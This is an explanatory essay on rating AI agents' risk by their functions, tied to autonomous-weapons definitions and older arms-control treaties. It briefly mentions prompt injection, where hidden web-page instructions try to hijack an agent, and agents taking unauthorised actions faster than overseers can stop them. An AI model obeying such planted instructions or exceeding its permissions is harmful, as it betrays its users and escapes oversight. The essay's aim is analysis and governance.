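# Classifying the Risk of AI Agents by Their Critical Functions

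## What there is to classify in an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that works toward a goal in several steps and acts on other systems as it does so. Most current agents use a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, to choose those steps. Companies use agents to write and test code, answer customers and handle routine office work. Because agents can change files, send messages and spend money, governments and the companies that deploy them want to tell the risky ones from the fairly harmless ones. They first have to decide what to rate. They could rate the agent as a whole, or they could rate the particular things it does, in which case issuing a payment and looking up an address would get different ratings even when the same agent does both.

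### How an agent carries out a request

"AI agent" has no settled definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes most agents as planning, deciding and acting with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user sets. An LLM agent, the kind at issue here, is a large language model that is connected to tools and that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal. A tool is software that the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model. A language model can draft an email on its own, for example, but needs a tool to send it.

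Suppose an office manager uses an AI application to order two boxes of printer paper from her usual supplier. The application gets a list of available tools from the supplier's server. Each entry has a name, a specification of the tool's inputs, and usually a description in ordinary language. The application passes this list to the model along with the manager's request. The model then writes a tool call, which is a single request to a piece of software, containing the tool's name and the values for its inputs, called arguments. The application sends the call to the server, which runs its own code and returns a result. The application adds that result to the text the model is working from, and the model writes either another call or a final answer to the manager.

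The message formats in this exchange come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used open standard for offering tools to agents. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024. Before then, developers had to build a custom connection for every new data source, as Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains. A program that offers tools in the standard format is called an MCP server, and any application that follows the standard can use it. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

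Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the protocol's current specification of tools, contains a shopping example that fits the manager's request. The `create_basket` tool takes no arguments and returns an identifier for a new, empty basket. The next call, to `add_item`, requires that identifier and a product code. The protocol keeps no link between the two calls, so the model has to copy the identifier from the first result into the second call. To buy the paper, the agent would need at least one more call, such as one to a checkout tool.

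A chain like this, in which each step's output feeds the next, is a tool pipeline. Several agents can share a pipeline. IMDA describes sequential setups, in which each agent's output becomes the next agent's input, and supervisor setups, in which one agent calls another as if it were a tool.

In the shopping example, nobody wrote the sequence of calls in advance, and this matters for classification. If a call fails, the server can return an error in words (the specification's example is a departure date that has already passed), and the model can correct the argument and try again, or try something else. A person who had read the list of tools beforehand would know which calls were possible, but not which ones the agent would make or in what order.

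All the calls also have the same form, a name and some arguments, whether they create an empty basket or commit the company to a purchase. A tool's author may attach notes on how it behaves, but the specification requires applications to treat those notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. So anyone who wants to know how much a call matters has to look at what the tool does when called.

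Permissions are the rules for which tools an agent may call and what it may read or change with them. They could, for example, let the manager's agent fill baskets but not pay for them. Permissions can be set in more than one place. Under the Model Context Protocol, the application that runs the model controls which servers it connects to and when it must ask the user for consent. The server can add limits by showing a shorter list of tools to a caller whose credentials cover less. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

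### The model, the system and the function

A risk rating could apply to the model, the deployed system or a single function. The model is the trained network that produces the text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the engine of an AI system. The system is the model together with everything built around it. For an agent, that means its instructions, stored memory, tools and permissions, the checks and logs on its actions, and any role people have in approving those actions.

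A function is something a system does that one can describe without naming the parts that do it. Releasing a payment is a function, and so is deleting a customer's record. (Programmers also use the word for a block of code, which is a different thing.)

An agent's functions do not match its tools one to one. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) points out that several competing search products all give an agent the same ability, while a single MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code. According to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a web browser if it has the user's login, or by running code if it has the right access token. Removing the dedicated tool would close only the first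 of these routes, so the function could still be available.

The three ratings differ when two products use the same model. For example, a company might use one model in a search assistant, which can only read and summarise web pages, and in an agent that can send cryptocurrency from a customer's account. A rating of the model has to be the same for both, even though the two systems are plainly not equally dangerous. According to Stein, the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the tools determine whether the misbehaviour turns into a harmful action.

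That seems right to me as far as direct action goes, though it should not make the search assistant sound safe.

It cannot empty the account, but it can give its user a wrong answer that the user then acts on. It can also come across a web page with hidden instructions meant to hijack it, an attack known as prompt injection.

Ratings also differ within the second product. The agent reads the account balance and sends the money with the same model, and perhaps through the same server, but an error in reading the balance does far less harm than an error in sending the money. IMDA reports that Dayos, an enterprise software company, found similar differences among the tasks of the agent that handles its internal IT requests. Its staff scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now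 resolves password resets without an engineer. It may diagnose a failed connection between two systems, but an engineer has to approve the repair, and it does not handle security changes. Because its autonomy varies with the type of request, it is hard to assign the agent as a whole a single autonomy level.

### How much an agent does alone, and how much harm it can do

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent decides how to pursue a goal without a person directing or approving its steps. It depends on how people set the agent up. Stein contrasts voice assistants such as Siri, which ask the user for input at most steps, with coding agents that a user can configure to take many steps from one prompt. At the low end of IMDA's range, a person reviews and approves every action. At the high end, the agent finishes the task without asking anyone, and people may audit its work afterwards.

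None of this settles how much damage an action can do, and for that safety engineers use a separate vocabulary. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. An agent that reads emails from strangers while it holds the authority to pay any account is in such a state, even if nothing has gone wrong yet; the harm needs a further condition, such as an email with planted instructions. Severity is how bad the worst credible harm from a hazard would be. (Khoo and colleagues use "hazard" for the damage itself, for example a data breach, so the word needs some care when moving between the two literatures.)

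Risk combines severity with likelihood. Some practitioners multiply the two, while IMDA says only that risk is a function of both. A likely mistake can still carry little risk if it is easy to undo. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong hour can rebook it, but an email to someone outside the company is harder to take back. IMDA counts reversibility among the factors that affect severity, along with whether the agent can only read data or can also change it. It counts autonomy among the factors that affect likelihood, because it reasons that an agent with more freedom is less predictable and so more likely to err.

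IMDA also separates autonomy from what it calls action-space, the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. Its illustration is a software engineering agent in four versions:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose problems; cannot change files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result on its own |
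| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read a specific one; cannot change files or reach the web | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |

The version at the top left works with little supervision but cannot alter any files. The version at the bottom right can alter a great many files, though a person may be watching every step. A scale that measured only autonomy would rank the first version above the second.

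Action-space and severity often rise together, but they are different properties. An agent whose only tool wires money has a very small range of actions, yet it can do serious damage, far more than an agent with forty tools for reading public statistics.

Autonomy can raise the severity of harm as well as its likelihood. IMDA itself warns that agents can act too fast for their overseers to catch an unauthorised action in time. If an agent sends the same wrong payment two hundred times before anyone looks, the loss is larger than if a clerk had stopped the first one. Separating severity from likelihood is still useful, because a company can then see which one it is changing when it adds an approval step or removes a tool.

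Severity also depends on where an agent works. In January 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI centre brought together about 140 experts to discuss how to classify agents' tools. NIST's summary, *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, reports that participants treated risk and autonomy as separate ways to sort tools, and cautions that sorting by risk depends on the conditions of deployment. A tool that runs code can do more harm on a hospital's live database than in a sealed test environment. This makes it hard to rate a function once and reuse the rating everywhere, since "runs code" describes both cases.

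### The views in dispute

A critical function is one that people single out because leaving it to a machine raises the main legal, ethical or safety concern. The idea comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asks whether a weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. For an office agent, paying a supplier would be a plausible critical function, unlike drafting the note that goes with the payment.

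Supporters of function-level classification, including Khoo and colleagues, would rate each thing an agent can do separately and put the strictest controls on those with the most serious consequences. Supporters of a whole-system label would give the whole deployed agent one rating, such as an autonomy level or "high-risk". Safety engineers who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of looking for hazards before they cause harm, would first examine the commands and feedback that pass between the parts of a system, including the people in it, and ask which could be unsafe.

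## The Red Cross definition of autonomous weapons by their critical functions

Armed forces have automated parts of their weapons for decades. Autopilots fly military aircraft, missiles steer themselves to coordinates, and software manages sensors and checks equipment for faults. If "autonomous" described whole weapons, it would cover much ordinary equipment, including a drone that flies itself home after its pilot has chosen and struck a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and protects people affected by war, is concerned more narrowly with machines that apply force when no person has chosen the particular target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes a 2018 Swiss statement, which likewise held that what matters is the kind of task a machine performs autonomously.

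### What the ICRC includes and leaves out

The ICRC set out this approach in March 2014, at a meeting in Geneva with representatives of 21 states and 13 independent experts. For that meeting, ICRC (2014) defined autonomous weapons as those that can independently select and attack targets. It named four critical functions: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking a target. One speaker pointed out that a weapon need not be very complex to be autonomous, and that some weapons had performed these functions automatically for many years.

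The ICRC's 2026 position paper uses two verbs, "select" and "engage", where engaging a target means applying force to it. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, weight or radio signals. The weapon applies force when the measurements fit a target profile, which is a general description that sensors can check, for instance the shape of a type of military vehicle, its radar signature, or its speed and direction.

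The person who activates such a weapon knows what kind of target it is meant to strike, but not which one it will strike, or exactly when and where. The law of armed conflict requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, which is difficult without these details. The ICRC therefore argues that a commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not help much if the weapon might mistake a lorry for one.

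Several weapons already in use fit the definition. Close-in weapon systems, such as the Phalanx gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, find and shoot down incoming missiles. Mines also fit, as do some loitering munitions, which stay in the air over an area until they find a target. None of these has to use artificial intelligence. A weapon can also fit the definition when a person supervises it. An operator watches almost every autonomous weapon now in service, except mines, and can cancel an attack, but the weapon will fire if the operator does nothing.

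The ICRC leaves out weapons that automate only other functions, such as navigation or "locking on" to a target that a person has already defined. Its paper also excludes decision-support systems, which are computer tools that help people make decisions, for example by recommending targets, but do not apply force themselves.

The ICRC does not want to ban every weapon that fits its definition. It wants a treaty to prohibit those that target people and those whose effects their users cannot understand or predict. For the rest, it proposes limits on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians, along with effective human supervision. A ship's defensive gun could therefore count as an autonomous weapon and remain lawful. Governments still care a great deal about the definition because it determines which of their existing weapons new rules would cover.

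### How the list of functions changed

Most of the drafting has taken place in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Sari uses the group's records to reconstruct how the wording changed.

| Date | Body | Functions named |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | ICRC | Acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking |
| 2015 | ICRC | Select and attack, where "select" includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking |
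| 2019 | GGE | Identification, selection or engagement |
| August 2024 | GGE | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks |
| November 2024 | GGE | Identify and/or select, and engage |
| May 2025 | GGE | Select and engage |
| December 2025 | GGE | Identify, select and engage |
| June 2026 | GGE | Identify, select and engage, except where people determine the specific target or group of targets |

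In 2015 the ICRC defined "select" to include most of the functions on its 2014 list, so that finding a target and choosing it became one function. The Phalanx gun selects its targets under this definition, but not under the narrower view that the United Kingdom took in 2018. The UK accepted that the gun could detect a target from parameters that a person had set, but denied that it could detect and select one by its own reasoning.

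The GGE listed identification separately in 2019, in its first agreed conclusion. Its Chair removed the word in May 2025, reasoning that "select" already included it. Many delegations liked the shorter text because it left fewer loopholes. Others objected that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and that merging them could blur the line between autonomous weapons and weapons outside the group's remit. The ICRC then proposed putting "identify" back, reversing its 2015 position. Under its proposed definition, a system identifies by scanning an environment and matching a person or object against a target profile.

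In December, the Chair restored the verb but not its definition. The resulting text, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), also has a new subparagraph A, under which a weapon still counts as autonomous when a person has set the parameters of its targets. Without this clause, a manufacturer could have argued that its weapon never "identifies" anything, because an engineer wrote the target profile.

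In March 2026 some delegations warned that the new clause could extend the definition to homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully. The Chair therefore added a second sentence that month, and the table's last row shows its wording as of 5 June. A weapon falls outside the definition if someone determines its specific target, such as one particular radar, but stays within it if they only set parameters, such as the type of radar to look for.

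### Three weapons under "and" and "or"

A weapon qualifies if it performs any one of the functions autonomously when the definition joins them with "or", but it must perform all three when the definition uses "and". The Chair's summary of the first 2025 session records a split on this point. Some delegations wanted a broad definition that would cover every autonomous weapon, while others wanted to avoid regulating existing weapons that they did not consider autonomous weapons.

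The table applies the wording literally to three weapons.

| | ICRC, 2026 | GGE, 2019 ("or") | GGE, June 2026 ("and", with the exclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harpy loitering munition** | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| **Homing missile sent against one chosen radar** | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| **Mine** | Covered | Covered | Usually read as not covered |

Operators launch the Harpy, an Israeli munition, into a predefined area. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures, and attacks any match without human confirmation. People choose the type of target, and the munition finds the individual target. Sari counts this as genuine target selection, and the Harpy qualifies whether the definition joins the functions with "and" or "or". The narrow British reading of 2018 would make even this case doubtful, because the signature library is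 also a set of parameters that people supplied.

An anti-radiation missile also homes in on radar emissions. When a crew fires one at an air defence radar they have already chosen, the missile's seeker improves its aim but does not choose between targets, so both the ICRC and the June text exclude it. If "or" joined selecting and engaging, the missile would qualify because it carries out the engagement by itself after launch.

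The crew could also widen the settings to let the missile attack any radar of a certain class within a search area. Sari observes that the missile then starts to resemble the Harpy, although its hardware is unchanged. The categories were already hard to tell apart in 2014. At the ICRC's meeting that year, a speaker explaining US policy classed loitering munitions that search an area for radars as autonomous weapons and homing munitions that search an area for tanks as semi-autonomous ones, although the two seem to function in the same way.

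The ICRC and much of the GGE disagree about whether mines are autonomous weapons. The ICRC calls them "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, because a sensor triggers the force after a person has laid and armed the device. Sari replies that a mine typically applies no criteria to discriminate between targets and makes no choice, but merely reacts. Participants in the GGE widely regard mines as outside the definition, and an older protocol to the same convention already regulates them. The June exclusion cannot be what excludes mines, since the soldier who lays a mine does not determine who will step on it. Mines fall outside the definition only if "identify" or "select" requires more than a response to pressure.

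### Capability, timing and lethality

The GGE kept revising the text during its final session. It adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The definition is in paragraph 25.

Before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, the Chair put on record the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" in that paragraph govern the whole definition, so a weapon's intended purpose and primary function make no difference. The group had considered proposals based on those two criteria but had not adopted them.

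The missile with adjustable settings can always choose among radars, but on some flights its crew has chosen the radar for it. The main definition depends on what the weapon can do, while the exclusion depends on what people did in a particular attack. The Chair told delegations to read the provisions together, which leaves some doubt about whether such a missile is always an autonomous weapon or only when its crew lets it choose the radar.

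Delegations also had to decide what makes a group of targets "specific". In a debate on 1 September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway gave examples. One vehicle with a known number plate would be a specific target, and a convoy of tanks on a particular road would be a specific group. Three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not be a group, even if the operator had picked out each of them, so a weapon sent after all three would still count as autonomous.

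Three days later, the Chair gave a looser explanation, in which a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The exclusion does not apply if the personnel name only a class of targets and the system finds the members. This settles the Harpy's case, but not clearly that of Norway's three soldiers, whom the personnel have also determined.

States also disagreed about timing. One draft would have excluded a weapon from the definition only if people had determined both the target and the moment of engagement. Israel wanted to delete the second condition, arguing that the essential question was who determined the target. China pointed out that armed forces had used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know the exact moment of engagement. It argued that the condition would therefore cover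 many weapons that are not autonomous. Norway thought that people should have determined the circumstances of the engagement as well as the target. Singapore doubted that this was possible, because an operator can anticipate the circumstances but cannot control the weather or what an adversary does.

The word "lethal" raised a different problem because it describes an effect, while the rest of the definition describes functions. *CCW Report*, a bulletin on the talks from the civil-society group Reaching Critical Will, records the argument that lethality is not a characteristic of a weapon system. Under the December 2025 text, a weapon can qualify even if people use it only to damage objects or cause injury. In September, Israel and Greece supported adding "with lethal force" to the main definition, but Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber weapons and weapons designed to be less than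 lethal.

### Sari's case against relying on the verbs

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, thinks the dispute over "and" and "or" rests on a misunderstanding of how targeting works. Both sides assume that identification and selection are separate jobs, and that either a person or a machine does all of each job. He tests these assumptions against the procedure that NATO forces follow for planned attacks.

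First, NATO's political council approves the kinds of target its forces may consider. Staff then look for candidates, research them and put them on a list. Reviewers check the intelligence and ask whether attacking each candidate would be lawful. Commanders rank the ones that pass and approve some. Finally, the crew must confirm before firing that the object it is aiming at is the approved target. People gather information and discard candidates throughout, so selection doesn't happen at a single moment.

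A deployed autonomous weapon takes over only the last part of this work. Before launching a Harpy, people do some of the identifying and selecting by deciding to attack radars, preparing the signatures and setting the boundaries of the search area. The munition then finds an individual radar that matches a signature and attacks it without further approval.

Sari considers it unrealistic, for now, to expect a deployed weapon to handle the full sequence, because it lacks a headquarters' computing power and access to intelligence. The usual counterexample is the Turkish Kargu-2 munition. A UN panel reported that forces used it in Libya in 2020 and that it had a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari answers that even if the report is accurate, it does not show that the munition researched or validated its own targets.

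The word "identify" makes matters worse, because GGE participants have used it in at least five senses:

1. Detecting that an object is present.
2. Confirming that an object is the particular target that a person has already chosen.
3. Matching an object to a stored target profile, which is now the dominant sense.
4. Preparing the profile and its criteria before activation, which people do.
5. Classifying an object in law as a military objective that forces may attack.

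The sense of "identify" that a definition uses can change which weapons it covers. Every weapon with a working sensor identifies things in the first sense, but the Harpy arguably identifies nothing in the fifth, because it compares signals and makes no legal judgement. If a definition uses the fifth sense and requires a weapon to perform all the listed functions, it might cover no existing weapon.

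Sari then criticizes the "and/or" wording of November 2024, which would have covered two arrangements besides the one in which the machine does everything. In the first, the machine identifies and engages targets while people make every selection. The June exclusion would remove such a weapon from the definition anyway, because people have determined the specific targets. In the second, the machine selects and engages targets while people do all the identifying. He finds this hard to imagine in practice. If the machine only applied preset criteria to targets that people had already identified, it would in effect be attacking targets that they had chosen.

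He also sees a weakness in the word "and". A force could keep a weapon outside the definition by having a person formally approve each target the machine proposes, even if that person never refuses. How carefully people review such proposals is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

He proposes returning to "select and engage", with "select" broad enough to include identification, but he would focus the definition on which selection tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the system.

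That division also affects legal duties. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The ICRC wants commanders to complete their legal assessment before they activate the weapon. Sari argues that the duty to verify concerns the actual object of the attack, so nobody can fully meet it until someone or something has identified that object, which for the Harpy happens in flight.

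### The case for keeping the list

Many governments still prefer three named functions. In another United Nations transcript of the talks, Nigeria called the list clear, functional and technologically neutral. Other delegations argued that naming identification separately helps align the text with the legal principle of distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians.

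The list is still useful in practice, despite Sari's argument. Besides its definition, the December 2025 text calls on states to review any modification that significantly affects a weapon's identification, selection or engagement functions. If a manufacturer gives a munition new image-recognition software, a reviewer can see that the change affects identification and that a new review is due. A test based on whether the division of labour has changed would be harder to apply, because almost any update shifts some work between people and machine.

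Every weapon involves some division of labour, so a definition based on it still needs a dividing line. Sari draws the line where the machine finds the individual target, and he acknowledges that subparagraph A of the GGE text draws it in almost the same place. He seems to be right that this clause, more than the verbs, decides hard cases such as the homing missile. But the list of verbs is still worth keeping, preferably with the definition of "identify" that the Chair dropped in December, because engineers and lawyers can use it to see which parts of the weapon to examine.

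### What the exclusion of decision-support systems leaves out

The definition covers only systems that apply force. Much of the automation in targeting happens earlier, at headquarters, where there is more data and computing power. The US military's Project Maven detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora system reportedly combines phone, image and location data to suggest targets to analysts. Neither system applies force itself. A decision-support system, by definition, requires at least one human decision between its output and the use of force.

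There is a reasonable legal argument for leaving these systems out. Existing weapons law applies to autonomous weapons because they are weapons, whereas a tool that recommends targets is closer to an intelligence product, and the person who orders the attack remains responsible for the attack.

The boundary is a problem because it depends on a human step that may be very small. Two systems might use the same software to find vehicles and rank them as targets. One sends a drone to attack the first vehicle on its list. The other shows that vehicle to an officer, who has twenty seconds to press "approve", and then sends the drone. Only the first clearly meets the definition, although the two may produce nearly the same attacks. Sari accepts that automation can reduce an operator's decision to confirmation.

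The GGE's August 2024 draft might have narrowed this gap. It referred to systems that identify, select and engage targets "or support the accomplishment of these tasks", which, read broadly, could have covered targeting software. The GGE dropped those words that November. The December 2025 text calls on states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but only in connection with autonomous weapons. People who use decision-support systems, and have to accept or reject each recommendation, seem at least as prone to that bias.

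### The November 2026 review conference

The September text gave governments an agreed starting point. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP news report, says that 128 countries accepted it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the text a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations but says that it does not fully reflect the progress made in the talks.

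The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and the legal news service Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented agreement. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

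The conference instead gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The definition could also change during that time, since the Chair described paragraph 25 as a "working characterization".

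## Other arms control treaties that define weapons by function

The GGE's definition is still a draft, and no government has yet had to give up a weapon because of it. Several older treaties also define weapons by what they do or what they are for, and some have bound governments for decades. Disputes over the wording usually came later, when a government wanted a weapon the treaty might forbid.

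### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and its list of components

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972 to stop each other from building a nationwide defence against long-range nuclear missiles. Article II, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an ABM system by its purpose of countering strategic ballistic missiles in flight. It then describes the system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V bans the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.

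The negotiators of the ABM Treaty knew that lasers or other inventions might one day replace interceptors. In Agreed Statement D, part of the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompany the treaty, they promised to discuss specific limits if anyone created ABM systems "based on other physical principles".

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence that came to include weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test systems using new physical concepts, and barred only their deployment. Until then, officials had told Congress and US allies that Article V of the treaty applied regardless of the technology used.

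Under the older reading, the list in Article II describes the hardware of 1972 and doesn't limit the definition. A laser in orbit that destroys strategic missiles serves the purpose in the definition, so it is an ABM system and Article V forbids testing it. Under McFarlane's reading, the definition covers only the three listed components. The laser isn't one of them, so only Agreed Statement D applies, which restricts deployment but not testing.

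McFarlane told Reagan in a memorandum that this interpretation "came to light" while officials were examining the treaty to find the boundaries of the SDI programme. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* reports that Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, complained that the interpretation would gut the treaty.

The reading had some basis, though. Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, thought the law was ambiguous. He wrote in October 1985 that the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems and that the Soviets had resisted them. But he also saw a drawback in reading single sentences in isolation. The United States was accusing the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet Union defended the radar by reading a different agreed statement in isolation, one that permits large radars for tracking objects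 in space.

Reagan's directive *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (11 October 1985) called the broader reading "fully justified" but kept the programme within the stricter one. Senator Sam Nunn later examined the Senate's 1972 debate and concluded that senators had understood the treaty to ban developing such weapons, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. The Clinton administration returned to the stricter reading in 1993.

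By then the phrase "other physical principles" itself needed a definition. In 1987 the Defense Department wanted to test a space-based interceptor that would destroy its target by hitting it. The 1972 treaty lists interceptor missiles, but the department's lawyers argued that this one was based on other physical principles because it steered by infrared and ultraviolet light instead of radar. Nitze asked whether the Soviet Union could then change the final guidance of its Galosh interceptors and ignore the treaty's limits on them, and he thought the commonsense answer was no.

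American officials also disagreed. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, noted in January 1988 that the SDI Organization classed all such collision interceptors as based on other physical principles. But the organization's director had testified that the ground-based version was not based on such principles.

Nitze said the gap existed because the drafters could not define technologies they did not yet understand. They still needed a list of components, since a limit of 100 launchers is useless unless both sides know what counts as a launcher. But they could have stated explicitly that the list gave examples and did not limit the definition.

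### Judging a capability by its tests

A good enough anti-aircraft missile might also hit a strategic missile, so Article VI of the ABM Treaty forbade both governments to give non-ABM weapons that capability or to test them "in an ABM mode". The testing ban was easier to police, because a government can often observe what another's missile is fired at, even though it cannot see everything the missile could do.

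The treaty did not define the phrase. In April 1972 the American delegation gave examples of what it covered, such as firing an interceptor at a target that follows the path of a strategic missile, or to an altitude higher than needed to intercept aircraft. The two governments agreed on a definition in 1978 but kept its details secret.

In the 1990s the United States wanted better defences against "theatre" missiles, which have shorter ranges and which Iraq had fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not limit such defences, but it had no precise line between theatre and strategic missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) explains that the old understanding no longer worked because missile ranges now overlapped. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had counted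 a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic, but China had since built a theatre missile that could fly 3,500 kilometres.

The American negotiators proposed counting an interceptor as an ABM weapon only if it had demonstrated the ability to destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. The Chinese missile reached about that speed, while modern strategic missiles reached at least 7. Russia wanted a threshold of 3 kilometres per second and a limit on the speed of the interceptor itself. It rejected the test of demonstrated capability because a defence might work against Russian missiles even if nobody had tried it on one.

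The Standing Consultative Commission, which handled questions of compliance, recorded the compromise of September 1997 in its *First Agreed Statement* (1997) and *Second Agreed Statement* (1997).

| | Interceptor speed up to 3 km/s | Interceptor speed above 3 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum target speed in tests** | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| **Maximum target range in tests** | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| **Space-based interceptors** | Always counted as faster than 3 km/s | Banned |
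| **Result if tests stay within the limits** | Automatically outside the ABM limits | Each government judges its own system's compliance |

The threshold of 3 kilometres per second suited existing plans. The US Army's main new interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8, so it qualified automatically. Two designs for the Navy flew at 4 or more and did not. The government building these faster systems, which worried Russia most, therefore had to judge for itself whether they complied with the treaty. The governments agreed to treat slower interceptors that passed the test as lacking the forbidden capability, but passing did not prove that they lacked it. The 1997 statements never took effect, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

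### SALT II and differences that a satellite can see

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced the SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979. It limited their missile launchers and heavy bombers. The United States never ratified the treaty but kept to its terms until 1986, when it exceeded one of the limits by putting a 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles into service.

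SALT II (1979) named the existing heavy bombers and added any future type that could carry out a heavy bomber's mission equally well. But the Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, a type on the list, as refuelling tankers. An American analyst could identify the type of aircraft from a satellite photograph, but not whether it was used as a bomber or a tanker.

The negotiators addressed this with "functionally related observable differences", visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a given mission. The Soviet Union had six months from the treaty's entry into force to give its tankers features showing that they could not serve as heavy bombers. The other side also had to be able to verify the differences by "national technical means", satellites and other equipment that a state can use without entering the other's territory.

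A stripe of paint would be visible but not "functionally related", because a painted tanker could still drop bombs. A tanker with its bomb bay permanently sealed would need rebuilding before it could drop bombs, and later photographs might show the rebuilding. Without a visible change of this kind, the United States would have had to take the Soviet Union's word for how it used the aircraft.

The treaty required less of existing bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles. They only had to look different from bombers that did not carry them. According to AirVectors, an aviation history site, the US Air Force added small extensions called "strakelets" to the wing roots of its missile-carrying B-52Gs. Strakelets are weaker evidence of what a bomber can do, because a bomber without them might be able to carry the same missiles.

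Cruise missiles themselves were even harder to classify. Huisken (1980) examined their part in the negotiations in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*. An outside observer could not reliably determine a cruise missile's range or warhead, and so its role, from its exterior, its test flights or what carried it. Under SALT II, if a government tested one missile beyond 600 kilometres, every missile of that type counted as long-range. The rule could include some missiles that would never fly that far, but it meant the other side did not have to check each one.

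The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the mission of one Soviet bomber, the Backfire. In his study of the aircraft, Stephen Croker classes it as a "gray area" weapon, one that can perform several missions and fits poorly into a treaty about strategic forces. The United States conceded that the Backfire would not count as a heavy bomber. In return, Leonid Brezhnev assured President Carter that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year, a limit that does not depend on the aircraft's mission.

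### Toxic chemicals and what their owners intend

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers some chemicals that ordinary factories use. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into some inks and dyes but can also be used to make mustard gas. Banning it would harm legitimate firms, but exempting it would help anyone trying to make the gas.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical and every ingredient used to make one as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also be consistent with that purpose. Inspectors cannot observe intent, but they can compare a factory's stock of thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas, with its orders for ink. The convention gives inspectors access to sites and records, which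 SALT II did not.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also contains three lists of chemicals, called schedules, for use in verification. Unlike the ABM Treaty, the convention makes clear that its lists do not limit the definition of a chemical weapon. The schedules did not include Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but it was still a chemical weapon because of what the attackers meant to do with it. Member states added Novichoks to the schedules the following year.

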